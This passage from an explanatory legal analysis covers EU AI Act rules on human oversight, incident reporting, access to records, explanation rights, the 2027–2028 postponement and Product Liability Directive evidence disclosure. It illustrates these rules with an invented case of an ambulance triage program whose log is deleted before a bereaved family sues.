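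For remote biometric identification, the Act comes closer to such a rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. However, national or EU lawmakers who consider the double check disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

Organisations may also struggle to prove that anyone was overseeing the system. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough proof. It recommends keeping evidence of who the reviewer is, what they are allowed to decide, when they must step in and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

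### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national regulator, called a market surveillance authority. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

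| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement affecting people in several countries | 2 days |

A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This helps preserve the system itself, but the article does not mention preserving the logs.

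The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the provider and then the regulator, although police forces can leave out sensitive operational data. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns, but they can only work that way if somebody suspects the AI was involved. In the invented case, the ambulance service might blame a late ambulance on a busy night and never consider the triage program. Article 73 also does not require anyone to tell the family.

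California, New York and Illinois have laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful AI models, whatever the models are used for. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's similar law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028. New York's deadline is much shorter than the EU's usual 15 days, but these state laws mainly concern catastrophes. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A single death after conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident under SB 53. California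 also exempts the reports from its public records law, so a family could not use that law to obtain one.

### Who may read the records

| Record | Regulators | Person affected | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | On a reasoned request to the provider | No right under the Act | No |
| Technical documentation and training data | Yes, where necessary for their work | No right under the Act | No |
| Source code | Only if necessary and other checks have not been enough | No right under the Act | No |
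| Serious incident report | National regulator, which notifies the Commission | No right under the Act | No |
| Explanation of a decision | No special rule | On request to the deployer | No |
| Register entry for most Annex III systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Register entry for police and migration systems | The Commission and certain national authorities | No | No |

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. Suppose an equality body suspected that the triage program gave lower priority to callers with foreign accents. Under the amended Article 77, it would ask the market surveillance authority for the documents, which would get them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This gives companies one point of contact, but it could delay the equality body's investigation if the market surveillance authority is slow. The equality body could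 still ask the company directly if another law gives it that power.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The amendment lets the office order a company to keep any data and documents the office needs to assess compliance. Such an order could prevent a log from being routinely deleted, but only if the office learns of the problem in time.

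Article 78 obliges regulators to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code, and to ask only for data they strictly need. Companies have a fair interest in this, because otherwise they would have to choose between helping a regulator and protecting a product from competitors. A family benefits from the regulator's access only if the regulator acts on what it finds. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. A complaint may lead the authority to read the log, but it does not entitle the family to see it.

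The Act allows more secrecy for the police and for migration, asylum and border authorities. It creates a public register of high-risk systems, but these authorities' systems go into a secure section that the public cannot read. Even that section omits the description of what data a system uses and how it works. If one of these authorities developed the system itself, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises, and only regulators' staff with security clearance may see it.

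Some secrecy is justified because a public list of police tools could help suspects avoid them, but a traveller wrongly flagged by a border system cannot look up that system in the register. For facial recognition run on recorded footage, the police must document each use in the case file and show it to the regulator on request. They can withhold operational data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Under the Act, the police first decide whether disclosure carries that risk, although the regulator may dispute their decision.

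### Explanations and trade secrets

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision significantly affects them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, they can ask what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Even an explanation that met this standard would not include the log.

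Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR covers significant decisions made solely by automated means, and the EU's Court of Justice clarified its requirements on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the customer's finances were rated too weak in an automated credit check. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, had reached that rating. The agency argued that its method was a trade secret.

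The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A company might instead explain how much the outcome would have changed if the personal data had been different. For example, it could tell an applicant that they would have been accepted if they had lived at the same address for two more years.

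The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the privacy regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the customer may see. This rules out both automatic disclosure and automatic refusal. It is a sensible compromise, because the company no longer decides alone whether its secrecy claim is justified. It also avoids the problem in *Reynolds*, where no judge read the disputed report.

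These rights are less useful after a death. The GDPR does not protect the data of dead people, though individual countries may do so. Article 86 of the AI Act gives the right to an explanation to the person subject to the decision, and it is unclear whether a relative could use it. The family in the ambulance case would probably have to sue to get the evidence.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on classification, logging, retention and human oversight:

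| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring or emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers said they changed the timetable mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. Companies would have had to prove compliance without finished standards and, in some countries, without a regulator to consult. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites a Commission estimate that the change would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million.

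Consumer and civil society groups opposed the change. BEUC was concerned about the delay, and a coalition of civil society groups and trade unions had called for a halt to any attempt to reopen the Act. According to Niestadt, the Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered its proposals technical, and some of those it consulted disagreed.

The Commission originally wanted the rules to start some months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states rejected this and chose fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

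Lawmakers could have started the log retention duty on time and postponed the rest. A provider might reasonably want a standard before it certifies the accuracy of a medical system, but it does not need one to keep existing logs for six months.

A system already on the market before the new start date in December 2027 is exempt unless its provider significantly changes the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch before then and to avoid major changes afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. That date comes from the rule on systems already on the market, although Cooley, a law firm, presents it as the deadline for all systems intended for public authorities.

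The amendment did not postpone Articles 73 and 86, which are in other chapters. The duty to report incidents has been in force since 2 August 2026, according to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But both articles apply to high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that define high-risk, so it is doubtful that a family could rely on either article before December 2027.

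### Getting evidence through a court

The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on sale or into service after that date. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which lacks the new directive's rules on disclosing evidence.

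An injured person can get evidence from the manufacturer in four steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document.
3. The court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, if the cost and effort are reasonable.
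4. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

This rule works in the opposite direction from the English presumption that a computer was working properly. It also gives manufacturers less reason to hide a damaging log, since they may lose the argument about the defect anyway. The claimant still has to prove the damage and, usually, that the defect caused it, but the court presumes the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect.

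The court must also presume a defect if a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's introduction gives the example of a product that lacks the logging functions required by law. Once the AI Act's logging duty applies, selling a high-risk system that cannot keep a log could therefore weaken the provider's defence.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination alone, so a household that wrongly lost its benefits could not use it. The disclosure order applies only to the other side in the lawsuit. If the family sues the software company but the ambulance service holds the log, the family will have to rely on national rules for getting evidence from third parties.

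In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose and preserve evidence, in some cases before a lawsuit began. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### A log deleted before the family knew

Suppose the patient in call 1042 died because the ambulance came too late. The triage program first went on sale in January 2028, so both the AI Act and the new directive apply. At first the family blames the delay on a busy night. Fourteen months later, a newspaper reports that the program has been misranking calls.

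| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 2028 | The patient dies |
| 3 September 2028 | The six-month minimum ends, and the log can be deleted |
| 3 May 2029 | The family learns about the program |
| 3 May 2032 | The family's time to sue runs out |

The directive gives claimants three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The log could be deleted eight months before the family had any reason to ask for it, and 44 months before the deadline to sue. The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the program goes on sale. The description of how the program was supposed to work will therefore be kept much longer than the log of what it did that night.

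The presumption of a defect would probably not help the family, because the manufacturer has to disclose only evidence it has, and a company that deleted the log on schedule would not be withholding it. The family could still ask the court to presume a defect on the ground that the case is too technically complex to prove. But they would first have to show that a defect was likely, which is hard without the log.

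The family's better argument is that six months is only a minimum. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. For a program that ranks emergency calls, a court could decide that this period should be long enough to allow for investigations and lawsuits. Such a ruling would not restore the log, however, and it is unclear whether the family would gain anything from proving the breach.

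Privacy is a better reason than storage costs for deleting the log early, because the log contains health information about everyone who called, and the GDPR limits how long organisations may keep that information. If the service handles a million calls a year and writes 20 entries of 500 bytes for each, a year's log takes up 10 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick.

Lawmakers could meet both concerns by requiring longer retention only for calls followed by a death or serious injury. The ambulance service would usually know which calls those were, even if it didn't suspect the software. It could keep those records under restricted access for ten years, after which the directive generally ends a manufacturer's liability, and delete the rest on schedule. Until the law requires this, a family that suspects an automated system contributed to the harm should ask both the provider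 and the deployer in writing, as soon as possible, to preserve the log.
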